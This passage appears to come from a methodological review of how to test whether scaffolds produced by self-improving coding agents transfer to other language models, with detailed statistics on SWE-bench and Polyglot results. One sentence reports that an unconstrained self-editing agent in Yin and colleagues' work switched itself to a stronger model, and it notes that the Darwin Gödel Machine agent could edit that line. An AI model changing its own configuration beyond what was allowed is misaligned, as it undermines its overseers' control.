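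An evolved scaffold may make more attempts, call the model more often or run for longer than the seed agent, and extra attempts help nearly any model. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that one coding agent solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks per attempt, but 52.9% at least once in five attempts. To gain all 18.5 points, a scaffold would have to pick a successful attempt whenever there was one, but it could gain some of them without any better way of working. The seed agent therefore needs the same budget, which may mean giving it several attempts and the same method for choosing among them.

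Two models may receive tool descriptions in the same format and work under the same time limit. An edit that stops an agent from breaking the format or running out of time will then help both, but may be useless with a different format or a looser limit. Testing models from other families, through other providers and with looser limits, can show whether the edit depends on these shared conditions.

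Counting the attempts that end with no answer also helps. Wang and colleagues found that scaffolds usually differ more in how often they produce an answer than in their scores on the questions they all answer. In *CoTrace* (2026), one trained model left 155 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks without a patch in mini-SWE-agent, but only 64 in a scaffold developed alongside the model. Its score rose from 24.7% to 35.0%. The higher score seems to reflect the agent finishing its work more often, which may or may not involve better programming.

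Transfer results also depend on which new models are tested. A newer version of the run's model may behave much like it, so a positive result is weak evidence of generality. A much stronger model may already avoid the mistakes the scaffold fixes, and a much weaker one may be unable to follow the scaffold's instructions. Testing on a weaker model, a stronger model and at least one from another family is more informative than testing on three closely related models.

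### A fresh run as the yardstick

A positive gain on the new model doesn't show how much of the possible gain has transferred. For that, researchers can start a fresh improvement run on the new model, with the same seed agent, number of rounds and budget, and compare the results. If h* is the scaffold that the fresh run returns, the share of the gain that transfers is

[S(m′, h1) − S(m′, h0)] / [S(m′, h*) − S(m′, h0)].

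If the fresh run in the invented example reached 90%, the ratio would be 15/20, or 75%. The ratio is unreliable when the fresh run gains little, because small errors in measuring that gain then change the ratio a lot.

*SkillOpt* reports the three scores a transfer test needs: the baseline, the score after optimising directly for the target model, and the score after transfer. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) exchanged whole collections of learned skills between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The exchanged skills still helped, but less than skills that had evolved on the receiving model. This suggests a mix of general improvement and fit to one model, which is probably the usual case.

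*VERSE* (2026) measures transfer slightly differently. It first tests its transferred scaffolds unchanged, then develops both them and the original scaffold for two more rounds on the new model. If the transferred scaffold stays ahead after equal work, it saved some development work on the new model, even if its immediate gain was small.

### What a negative result shows

If the evolved agent does no better than the seed agent on the new model, the original gain is still real for anyone who uses the model from the run. But the result counts against the claim that the run found something useful to agents in general.

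A scaffold may fail to raise a new model's score because that model was already close to the maximum. The scaffold may also have broken for a trivial reason, such as a tool description that the new provider rejects, in which case nearly every task fails and the logs are full of identical errors. Researchers who find a one-line fix for this should report the scores with and without it, since the repaired agent is no longer the one that the self-improvement run produced.

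A scaffold combines several edits, and the harmful ones can cancel out the helpful ones. In *VERSE*, ten scaffolds moved to new models without further changes had an average gain close to zero. The paper suggests that fixes for common tool errors, such as wrong quotation marks in shell commands, transfer, while fixes for one model's quirks don't. Testing the edits one at a time on the new model would show whether that is right.

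A failed transfer also doesn't mean that the improvement method fails on the new model. In *SEAGym*, the scaffold evolved on GPT-5.4 lowered GLM's score by 7.3 points on familiar kinds of tasks, but GLM improved on such tasks with a scaffold evolved on GLM. The method worked for both models, but the scaffold it produced on GPT-5.4 did not suit GLM.

Finally, the test may simply have been too small to find a gain.

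### Sampling error and the number of tasks

A score S on n independent tasks, with one attempt each, has a standard error of √[S(1 − S)/n]. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks, so the standard error measures uncertainty about how the agent would do on similar tasks. The standard error of the difference between two separate scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

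*Mendel Gödel Machine* tests cross-model transfer on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For scores near 50%, the standard error on 60 tasks is 6.5 points for a single score and 9.1 points for the difference between two scores. The 95% confidence interval for a scaffold gain therefore extends about 18 points in either direction, so a measured gain of zero would be compatible with a large improvement.

To choose the number of tasks in advance, researchers need the smallest gain δ they care about, the risk of a false alarm they accept (usually 5%) and the chance they want of detecting a real gain (usually 80%). Without pairing, the number of tasks for each agent is

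n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / δ²,

where p0 and p1 are the expected scores. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,600 tasks for each agent. SWE-bench Verified has 500. Interactions are harder still, because they combine the errors of four scores. Detecting a 5-point interaction near 50% takes about 3,100 tasks in each of the four cells.

Pairing reduces the number of tasks required. The seed and evolved agents attempt the same tasks and both tend to fail the hard ones, so much of the variation cancels out. If ρ is the correlation between their results, pairing multiplies the required number by roughly 1 − ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,600 tasks become about 800. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that pairing reduced the requirement by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of models on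 a public leaderboard. He also warns about a common mistake. For three of the five calculators and formulas he checked, multiplying the output by 1 − ρ gives half the correct number of tasks.

When each agent attempts each task once, the standard paired test is McNemar's. It ignores tasks on which both agents succeed or both fail. With b tasks that only the evolved agent solves and c that only the seed agent solves, the test statistic, which *LLMAdBench* (2026) writes out with a correction for small samples, is

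χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The chi-squared approximation is unreliable when b + c is small, so *NeutronGym* (2026) uses an exact version, which computes the probability that b + c fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as b and c.

The same net gain can be statistically significant in one transfer test and not in another. Suppose the seed agent solves 24 of 60 tasks and the evolved agent solves 30, a gain of 10 percentage points. If the evolved agent gained 6 tasks and lost none, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.03. If it gained 12 and lost 6, the p-value is 0.24. Reports of transfer tests should therefore include the number of tasks gained and the number lost.

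*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) tested its added mechanisms on 52 SWE-bench Verified tasks against a control in which they did nothing. With the mechanisms, GLM 5.2 solved 28 tasks instead of 24, and a GPT model solved 34 instead of 29. Even if neither agent lost a task that its control solved, the exact test would give p-values of 0.125 and 0.06, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. The paper acknowledges that these are single runs and that it has not yet measured the variation between runs.

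McNemar's test checks only for a gain on one model. A significant gain on the run's model and a non-significant one on the new model don't prove that the gains differ. To test whether they differ, researchers should calculate the interaction (the difference between the two gains) for each task, then take the average and its standard error. If each task is attempted several times, the same method works with the task's average success rate in place of a single pass or fail.

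Several small positive results can be stronger evidence together than any one alone. Two of the gains in *Agentic Harness Engineering* were 2.3 points each, about two of the 89 tasks, which is well within the noise. But all five tests showed a gain. If the scaffold made no difference and the tests were independent, that would happen about once in 32 tries. The tests aren't fully independent, since they used the same tasks and the same two scaffolds, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

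### Repeating the runs

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, with ten runs of each combination at each temperature setting (temperature controls how random a model's choices are). Scores from identical set-ups differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. At the typical level of noise, they estimate that it takes 9 runs of each agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 2 runs to detect a 5-point one.

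Two runs of 500 tasks use far fewer tasks than the 1,600 above because the two calculations measure different things. Bjarnason and colleagues treat the 500 tasks as fixed and ask whether one agent would beat another on them again. Miller's formula also accounts for chance in which tasks were included in the benchmark, so a claim that a scaffold is better for programming in general should rest on that formula.

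Repeated attempts still help with that claim, up to a point. In Miller's example, where task difficulty varies evenly from impossible to certain, two attempts per task cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. More attempts can never cut it by more than two thirds. Tasks from the same software project may be alike, so 500 of them may carry less information than 500 independent tasks. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark.

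A team should fix the number of tasks and repeats before the test begins. If it checks the result after every batch and stops when it looks significant, it will get too many false positives. An agent that tests itself in every round has the same problem, so the anytime-valid paper uses tests that allow repeated checking and sets a fixed error budget for the whole run.

### The score of the best agent is too high

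An improvement run returns the agent with the best score, and the best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. If a run creates 40 agents that would each solve 40% of tasks in the long run, and scores each on 60 tasks, the highest score will on average be about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. Each standard deviation is up to 6.3 points, so the "best" agent could appear to solve almost 54% of the tasks without being better than the rest.

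Luck during the search can make a general improvement look like a fit to one model. Suppose a scaffold adds 10 points on both models, but luck adds another 5 to its score during the search. The recorded gain is then 15 points on the run's model and 10 on the new one, and a reader would wrongly conclude that a third of the gain failed to transfer. The gain on the run's model would also have dropped to 10 points if anyone had tested the agent again.

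Reporting only the best of several transfer results overstates the gain. Lin and colleagues define a model's benefit as its largest gain across three editing models. This is a reasonable way to estimate what the model could achieve, but it is biased upwards. If the three editing models are equally good and their errors are independent, the largest gain is on average 0.85 standard errors too high. Researchers who test several new models should report the results for all of them and adjust the p-values, for example with the Holm correction that *LLMAdBench* uses.

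To avoid crediting an evolved agent for a lucky score, testers can choose the agent first and then run all four cells again, including the two on the model it evolved with, using tasks that weren't used to choose it.

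## The Darwin Gödel Machine's transfer results

After each of the Darwin Gödel Machine's two improvement runs, Zhang and colleagues tested the seed agent and the best evolved agent with two other language models and published all the scores. On SWE-bench Verified, the evolved agent beat the seed agent by 10 points with one new model and by 40.5 with the other. But on Polyglot, it led by little more than one point with each model.

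### The two runs and what they changed

Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) wrote the edits in both 80-round runs and also attempted the SWE-bench tasks. On Polyglot, o3-mini attempted the tasks, partly because of rate limits on Claude. Scoring one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350 with Claude on SWE-bench and about $5 with o3-mini on Polyglot.

In the SWE-bench run, Zhang and colleagues tested the most promising agents on 200 tasks. In the Polyglot run they used at most 50 tasks per agent, so they later tested the seed agent and the highest-scoring agent on all 225 Polyglot tasks.

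Six published edits separate the SWE-bench winner from the seed agent:

1. The scaffold rejects a patch that is empty or changes only test files, resets the code and tries again, with at most three attempts in all.
2. The file viewer can show a chosen range of lines.
3. The editor replaces one exact piece of text, which must occur only once in the file. This command took the place of the old overwrite command.
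4. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the scaffold summarises everything except the last two messages and carries on.
5. The scaffold collects up to three valid patches, runs the project's existing tests on each of them, and has a model choose the best.
6. Later attempts can see the earlier patches and their test results, and a model now chooses only between patches that tie for the best test score.

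Like this agent, the Polyglot winner makes up to three attempts and passes the test results of earlier attempts on to later ones. Its editor also gained line ranges and string replacement, along with commands to insert text and undo an edit, but it kept the command that overwrites a whole file.

Most of this looks useful to any model, but a few details in the code matter when someone moves the SWE-bench agent to a new one. The line that names the solving model is in a file the agent can edit, so the agent could have switched to a stronger model, as Yin and colleagues' unconstrained agent did, but the published edits don't change that line. The scaffold also calls the function that picks between tied patches without passing on the name of the solving model. The function presumably uses a model of its own, which might stay in place when researchers replace the solver. If so, the agent running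 on o3-mini still had some help from another model, though only when patches tied.

The new file viewer's description also uses the arguments `minItems` and `maxItems`, which the Polyglot run's prompt banned. The agent evidently worked with o3-mini, since it solved a third of the tasks, but Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they had to repair the description first. The summarising step starts only if the provider's error message contains one of two phrases, so it might never run with a third provider.

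### All twelve scores

The table gives every score in the two transfer tests. The first row for each benchmark is the solving model from the run.

| Benchmark | Solving model | Seed agent | Evolved agent | Scaffold gain | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (200 tasks) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 | 21 to 39 |
| | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 | 1 to 19 |
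| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 | 32 to 49 |
| Polyglot (225 tasks) | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 | 9 to 24 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 | −7 to 10 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 | −8 to 10 |

Zhang and colleagues published the scores without intervals. The intervals here use the previous section's formula for two separate scores, with one attempt per task. One score, 36.8%, is slightly off, since no whole number of tasks out of 225 gives that percentage. The nearest is 83 tasks, or 36.9%, which would mean the evolved agent gained three tasks on each of the two Claude models.

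The next table applies the four-cell formulas, with m for the run's solving model and m′ for the new one.

| Benchmark and new model | G(m) | G(m′) | Interaction | Model effect, seed scaffold, M(h0) | Model effect, evolved scaffold, M(h1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 30.0 | 10.0 | −20.0 | 3.0 | −17.0 | 13.0 |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.0 | 40.5 | +10.5 | −1.0 | 9.5 | 39.5 |
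| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.5 | 1.3 | −15.2 | 17.8 | 2.6 | 19.1 |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.5 | 1.2 | −15.3 | 21.4 | 6.1 | 22.6 |

The choice of scale doesn't change how the gains rank here. On SWE-bench, the evolved scaffold removed 37.5% of the seed agent's failures with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 13% with o3-mini and 50% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Polyglot, it removed 19% with o3-mini and about 2% with each Claude model. Ranking the gains by log-odds gives the same order.

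### SWE-bench: a third of the gain on o3-mini, more than all of it on Claude 3.7 Sonnet

o3-mini scored 3 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the seed scaffold but 17 points lower in the evolved one. The evolved scaffold still raised the number of tasks o3-mini solved from 46 to 66, but Claude's gain was three times as large.

It is hard to say whether 10 points is a lot for o3-mini, because Zhang and colleagues didn't do a fresh improvement run on SWE-bench with o3-mini as the solver.

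Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained more from the scaffold than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model the scaffold evolved with. This is evidence that the scaffold did not suit only the habits of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because such a scaffold should have worked less well with any other model. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Anthropic's successor to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the two may well use file-editing tools in similar ways. The other SWE-bench test, with o3-mini, is harder to pass because that model comes from a different company.

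In the seed scaffold, the newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 38 tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 40. The newer model was ahead only in the evolved scaffold, by 9.5 points. If a team had upgraded from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 in the middle of this run and re-scored only the seed agent, it would have concluded that the upgrade made no difference and credited the 9.5 points to its own edits. A bridge run therefore has to include the current best agent.

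### Polyglot: swapping the model did as much as the whole run

On Polyglot, 80 rounds of self-improvement raised the agent's score with o3-mini from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the unimproved seed agent raised the score to 32.0%, a gain of 17.8 points. The two final scores differ by three tasks (72 against 69), so the model swap and the self-improvement run raised the score by about the same amount.

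The two gains also aren't additive. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet already in place, the evolved scaffold added only 1.3 points, so the credit depends almost completely on the order of the changes. Changing the scaffold first gives it credit for 16.5 of the 19.1 points (86%), while changing the model first leaves the scaffold with 1.3 (7%). Averaging the two orders gives the scaffold 8.9 points and the model 10.2, but the scaffold did not add 8.9 points on either model.

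The same applies to an upgrade in the middle of a run. Switching from o3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have raised the seed agent's score by 17.8 points at the start of the run and the best agent's score by 2.6 points at the end.

The scores suggest that the evolved scaffold fixed a problem that limited o3-mini much more than the Claude models. Replacing the seed scaffold with the evolved one raised o3-mini's score from 14.2% to 30.7%, nearly level with the two Claude models, which rose only from 32.0% to 33.3% and from 35.6% to 36.8%. A ceiling can't explain the Claude models' small gains, because both still failed about two thirds of the tasks. Extra attempts can't have helped them much either, since the evolved agent could make three and the seed agent only one.

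Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the modifying model in the Polyglot run and wrote every edit. The resulting scaffold helped o3-mini but did almost nothing for Claude, even though a model might be expected to write scaffolds that suit itself. The run kept or dropped edits according to o3-mini's scores, which seems to have mattered more here than which model wrote them.

The scaffold gained the most, 40.5 points, when it moved between two Anthropic models. In the three tests where it moved between Anthropic and OpenAI models, in either direction, it gained 10.0, 1.3 and 1.2 points. Four tests on two benchmarks are too few to establish a rule, and the benchmark may matter more than the company.

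### How much could be chance?

Both SWE-bench transfer gains are probably real. The interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far from zero. The interval for o3-mini starts at about one point, but its calculation doesn't account for both agents attempting the same 200 tasks. The evolved agent solved 20 more of them, a difference that would be significant under McNemar's test if no more than about 90 tasks were solved by only one of the two agents. Even if the agents' successes were unrelated, only about 82 such tasks would be expected.

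A paired test would not show a significant gain on Polyglot. At best, the evolved agent solved three extra tasks and lost none, which gives a p-value of 0.25 on the exact McNemar test. Any other case gives a higher p-value. So neither the 1.3-point nor the 1.2-point gain can be distinguished from zero. The upper ends of both intervals are about 10 points, however, which rules out a large benefit.

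The intervals for the interactions are wider:

- For o3-mini on SWE-bench, the interaction of −20.0 points has an interval of −32 to −8.
- For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench, the interval around +10.5 runs from −2 to 23, so it is likely but not certain that the newer model really gained more than the older one.
- For the Claude models on Polyglot, both intervals run from −27 to −4.

In three of the four comparisons, the scaffold helped the model used in the run more than it helped the new model, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

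The SWE-bench intervals are probably too narrow, because tasks from the same project tend to be alike. Of the 200 tasks, 153 come from the web framework Django, 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx and 22 from the astronomy library Astropy.

The intervals also don't cover variation between improvement runs. Zhang and colleagues repeated the Polyglot run three times and got an average score of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the method found similarly good agents each time. But they report transfer scores for only one evolved agent per benchmark, and another run might have found edits that help Claude more, or o3-mini less. They also give only one score per cell, possibly because of cost. At $350 for 60 tasks, one pass over the 200 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost almost $1,200.

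It may be possible to extract paired results without paying for new model calls, because Zhang and colleagues have released the seed agent's logs on both benchmarks and a folder with the model output from all the experiments in the paper. Counting the tasks that each agent solved and the other didn't would allow exact tests in place of the approximations above.

### The transfer tests reuse the selection tasks

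The 200 SWE-bench tasks include the 60 that the run used to decide which agents looked promising. The run also scored its best candidates on the other 140, and the highest scorer presumably became the final agent, so its 50.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is probably a little too high. The transfer scores may be too high as well, because edits that happen to suit these tasks carry over to a new model, though lucky attempts don't.

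The size of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain limits how much this can matter. The evolved agent solved 81 more tasks than the seed agent, so even if it implausibly gained all 60 selection tasks, it must have gained at least 21 of the other 140, or 15 percentage points. With o3-mini, the gain was 20 tasks, which could all be among the 60. Separate results for the 60 and the 140 would show how much of each gain comes from tasks that had less influence on the search, but Zhang and colleagues don't report them.

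The Polyglot scores allow a rough version of the check. During the run, the best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks and the seed agent solved 14.0%, a gain of 24 points. On all 225 tasks, the gain was 16.5 points. If the results on the 50 tasks were the same both times, the best agent solved 50 of the remaining 175 tasks and the seed agent solved 25. The score on unseen tasks therefore doubled, but the gain was about 14 points instead of 24. This reduces the size of the improvement for o3-mini but doesn't change the conclusion for the Claude models, which hardly gained at all.

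Zhang and colleagues also found that an agent evolved only on Python tasks helps with other programming languages. That test changed the tasks but not the model, so it can't show whether the scaffold works only with that model.

### Was the seed agent just too weak?

The SWE-bench results closely fit the explanation that the gain transferred because the seed agent was so weak.

The best evidence is a comparison of three agents on the same 200 tasks, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). The seed agent solved 20.0%, the evolved agent 50.0%, and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent built by humans, 51.0%. The run therefore closed 30 of the 31 percentage points between a bare-bones agent and a good public one. Zhang and colleagues describe the evolved agent as comparable to the best open-source scaffold and acknowledge that it falls short of the best closed ones.

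The seed agent's scores across models support the same conclusion. The three models scored between 19.0% and 23.0% in the seed scaffold and between 33.0% and 59.5% in the evolved one. If a newer model does no better than its predecessor, something other than the model is probably limiting both. The editor that overwrites whole files is a likely cause, since source files in a project like Django can be long.

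Polyglot is a rough control for this. Its tasks mostly ask for a solution from scratch in a single file, so an editor that rewrites the whole file should hurt much less. The Claude models did do better there with the seed scaffold, at 32.0% and 35.6%, and the evolved agent's better editor barely improved their scores. The two benchmarks differ in many other ways, so this is suggestive at best.

The seed agent also had a shell, and the shell tool's description included a command for reading lines 10 to 25 of a file. A model could also have made precise edits with shell commands, though models may have preferred the editor because the scaffold offered it for that purpose.

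The weak-seed explanation works less well for o3-mini on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues compared the evolved agent with Aider, which its developer had tuned against that benchmark for over a year. The seed agent scored below Aider and the evolved agent well above it. The comparison may slightly understate Aider's performance, because the public leaderboard allows a second attempt and this experiment did not. But on this evidence the run did more than catch up with human engineers. This complicates any claim that the self-improvement was both general and impressive, because the scaffold that did no better than existing human work transferred at least in part, while the one that beat human work did not transfer.

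The evolved agent scored 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Zhang and colleagues give no score for OpenHands or any other human-made scaffold with that model on the same 200 tasks. If OpenHands also gained 8 or 9 points from the newer model, the evolved scaffold was only as good as a public one on both models. If OpenHands stayed near 51%, the run found something that human engineers had missed, and its benefit appeared only with a newer model.

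The seed agent also had a smaller budget. The evolved agents make up to three attempts at a task, and Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents cost more to run, although cost and score don't always rise together. They report no score for a seed agent with the same budget, although its code already contained some of the parts needed to build one. The first published edit shows that the code imported the function for breaking ties between patches, and it already had a routine for running a project's tests, but the seed agent's normal workflow didn't combine them. The run connected these parts, which is useful engineering but less inventive than the list of six edits might suggest.

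### How much came from self-improvement?

The transfer tests don't measure how much of the gain on the run's model came from letting improved agents edit their successors. In one control experiment, the original seed agent made all the edits. This version reached 39.0% on SWE-bench and 28.0% on Polyglot, while the full system reached 50.0% and 38.0%. A fixed editor plus an archive therefore produced 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 gained on the 50 Polyglot tasks. Letting improved agents do the editing accounts for the remaining 11 and 10 points.

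Another control always picked the highest-scoring agent as the parent and reached 39.7% on SWE-bench. A version that kept no archive and always edited the latest working agent rose only to 23.0%. All these comparisons use the same models, so a model swap can't explain the differences in score.

Transfer scores exist only for the best agent from the full system, so it is unknown whether the 39.0% agent from the fixed-editor control would have gained as much on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If it had gained, say, 25 points, most of the transferred improvement would have come from the search and the weak starting point, and little from agents improving their own ability to improve. Testing this would require running the control's best agent on o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which adds two evaluations because the seed agent's scores already exist.

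### The published conclusion

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system's improvements "generalize across FMs" (foundation models) "rather than being tightly coupled to the specific FM" used in the run. They repeat this conclusion for the Polyglot scores in an appendix. Sakana AI, which built the system with Jeff Clune's lab at the University of British Columbia, goes a little further on its web page *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, crediting the system with "general agent design improvements rather than just model-specific tricks".

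There is a good case for the conclusion on SWE-bench. The evolved agent solved 43% more tasks than the seed agent with a model from a different company, and three times as many with a newer Claude. It scored at least as high as the seed agent in all four transfer tests. The evolved agent is the better choice of the two for an untested model, if the extra cost is acceptable. The edits also look general.

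The Polyglot scores don't support the same claim. The gains of 1.3 and 1.2 points are about a tenth of the original gain or less, which is what one would expect from a scaffold that fits o3-mini and happens to be harmless with other models. They are also compatible with a small real benefit. A scaffold that only fits o3-mini can fairly be called "tightly coupled", unless not hurting the other models is enough to rule that out. Sakana AI illustrates the claim in its text with o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench. The Polyglot transfer scores appear only in a panel of the accompanying figure, where it is easy to miss how small the differences are.

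The wording matters because other people repeat it. The Decoder reported that the upgrades also helped models other than the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is true of the SWE-bench agent, but the article doesn't mention that the Polyglot agent behaved differently. Zhang and colleagues' abstract for their poster at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, is more restrained. It reports the two gains on the original models and makes no claim about transfer.

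A more careful statement would describe the two agents separately. The SWE-bench agent showed a third of its gain with o3-mini and at least its full gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, probably in large part because the seed agent lacked a decent editor. The Polyglot agent's gain did not transfer beyond o3-mini.

The transfer tests replaced only the model that solves the tasks, so they don't show whether the evolved agent would also be better at editing scaffolds when it runs on Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o3-mini. That question bears most directly on the claim of self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that codes better will also be better at rewriting itself, and the fixed-editor control gives that assumption some support for the models in the run. The later *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) also replaces only the solving model. To test editing, researchers could have the seed agent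 and the evolved agent each modify the same set of scaffolds on the new model, then score the results with one fixed solver.

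## Transfer results of later self-improving agents

Before the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers were testing whether automatically designed agents transfer to other language models. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune had a language model write new agents as code, drawing on an archive of earlier designs. *Mendel Gödel Machine* reports that these agents transferred across both tasks and models. All three researchers later worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which applied the same kind of test to an agent that edits itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) traces agents that modify their own scaffolds back to the Self-Taught Optimizer and the Gödel Agent.

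Several teams have since published transfer scores for newer self-improving agents, and nearly all of the scores look like gains. The strength of this evidence depends mostly on whether the team also ran the seed agent on the new model, and on what else changed along with the model.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine: a new model and new tasks at once

The Huxley-Gödel Machine builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine's code but chooses parents by the pooled successes and failures of each agent and all its descendants, because a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. In the largest run, the seed agent had only a shell tool, and GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. Over 8,000 attempts at the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%.

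Wang and colleagues then tested the evolved agent on SWE-bench Lite, first with GPT-5 mini and then with the larger GPT-5. Lite shares 93 of its 300 tasks with Verified, so they report one score for all 300 tasks and another for the 207 that the run had not used. The task counts in the table are calculated from their percentages.

| Scaffold | Model | 207 unseen tasks | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
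| Seed agent | GPT-5 mini | 34.8% (72) | 44.0% (132) |
| Evolved agent | GPT-5 mini | 40.1% (83) | 49.0% (147) |
| Seed agent | GPT-5 | not given | not given |
| Evolved agent | GPT-5 | 48.8% (101) | 57.3% (172) |
| SWE-agent | GPT-5 mini | 39.6% (82) | 47.6% (143) |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.3% (100) | 56.7% (170) |

With GPT-5 mini, the comparison is sound. The evolved agent solved 11 more of the 207 unseen tasks than the seed agent, a gain of 5.3 points, and 4 more of the 93 tasks already used in the run, a gain of 4.3 points. The agent therefore does not seem to have improved more on the tasks used in the run, although the 95% interval for the 5.3-point gain is about 9 points either way.

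The score on unseen tasks rose by 14.0 points from the seed agent on GPT-5 mini to the evolved agent on GPT-5. The evolved scaffold added 5.3 points on GPT-5 mini, and switching the evolved agent to GPT-5 added the other 8.7. The scaffold's gain on GPT-5 can't be calculated because the seed agent's score on that model is missing.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's results show that a guess at how the seed and evolved agents here compare on GPT-5 could be far off. On Polyglot, switching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the score of the Darwin Gödel Machine's seed agent by 15 points more than that of its evolved agent. If GPT-5 had the same effect here, the evolved agent would score about 10 points lower than the seed agent. On SWE-bench, switching to Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the evolved agent's score by 10.5 points more than the seed agent's. The same effect here would put the evolved agent about 16 points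 ahead. A high seed score on GPT-5 wouldn't be surprising, since mini-SWE-agent also gives the model only a shell and does well with recent models.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the evolved agent's design carries over to models of different sizes and doesn't depend on any one model. They cite its result with GPT-5, which beat every officially checked entry on the SWE-bench Lite leaderboard. But the best of those entries, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, solved only two fewer tasks, and it used a different model and scaffold. When both scaffolds ran on GPT-5 mini, the evolved agent solved one more unseen task than SWE-agent. This is good evidence that the run matched a human-made scaffold on GPT-5 mini, the model it used. It is little evidence of how the scaffolds compare on GPT-5, because the results include no score for SWE-agent or the seed agent with that model. Testing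 the seed agent on GPT-5 would have taken 300 more task attempts, while the run used 8,000.

GPT-5 may have written the edits to the scaffold it was tested with. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, GPT-5 wrote the edits and GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. Wang and colleagues don't say which model wrote the edits in the larger run. If it was GPT-5 again, the test transferred the scaffold to the model that had edited it, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot test did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

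On SWE-bench-Live Lite, a set of newer tasks, the evolved agent scored 27.0% with GPT-5.1 Codex mini, compared with 24.7% for the previous leader. The model and the tasks both changed, and the only comparison is with another team's entry.

### The Mendel Gödel Machine: from Qwen to DeepSeek

*Mendel Gödel Machine* reports results for the conditions missing from the Huxley-Gödel Machine's test, though for different scaffolds. The experimenters ran the Huxley method and their own from the same seed agent on the same 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with a budget of 200 task attempts and 24 edits for each method. The Huxley method bases an edit on one failed attempt. The Mendel method can also base an edit on a comparison of several attempts by the same agent, or of attempts at the same task by agents from different lineages. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, both wrote the edits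 and solved the tasks.

After the runs, the experimenters froze the evolved scaffolds and moved them to two models from DeepSeek, V4-Flash and V4-Pro:

- On Qwen, the seed agent solved 41 of the 60 tasks, the Huxley scaffold 44 and the Mendel scaffold 47.
- On V4-Flash, the same three agents solved 30, 36 and 40.
- On V4-Pro, they solved 27, 42 and 45.

Both scaffolds therefore gained more on the new models than on the one they evolved with. The Mendel scaffold gained 10 points on Qwen, 16.7 on V4-Flash and 30 on V4-Pro. The order is the same when the gain is measured as the share of the seed agent's failures that the scaffold removed, which was 32% on Qwen, 33% on V4-Flash and 55% on V4-Pro.

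Sixty tasks are too few to estimate these gains precisely. Without pairing, the 95% interval for the gain on V4-Pro runs from about 13 to 47 points, and the interval for V4-Flash just includes zero. The interval is −6 to 26 for the gain on Qwen, which is the basis of the claim that the agent improved itself. The Huxley and Mendel gains on V4-Pro are also measured against the same seed score, 45.0%, which has a standard error of 6.4 points. If that score is low by chance, both gains are too large by the same amount.

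The experimenters ran Qwen with its thinking mode on, so it reasoned at length before each step, and ran the DeepSeek models with thinking off. The transfer test therefore changed both the model and the thinking mode. V4-Pro, which the paper calls the stronger model, solved 14 fewer tasks than Qwen in the seed scaffold and only 2 fewer in the Mendel one. That is a large gain for V4-Pro without thinking, but these scores don't show whether the scaffold would still help with thinking on. The experimenters used a preview release of the DeepSeek models through the company's API, so anyone repeating the test later may get a different version.

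The paper also concludes that the Mendel scaffold transfers "more strongly and consistently" than the Huxley one. Mendel led by three of 60 tasks on Qwen, four on V4-Flash and three on V4-Pro. It stayed ahead after both model swaps, but its lead hardly grew, and a difference of three or four tasks is well within the noise.

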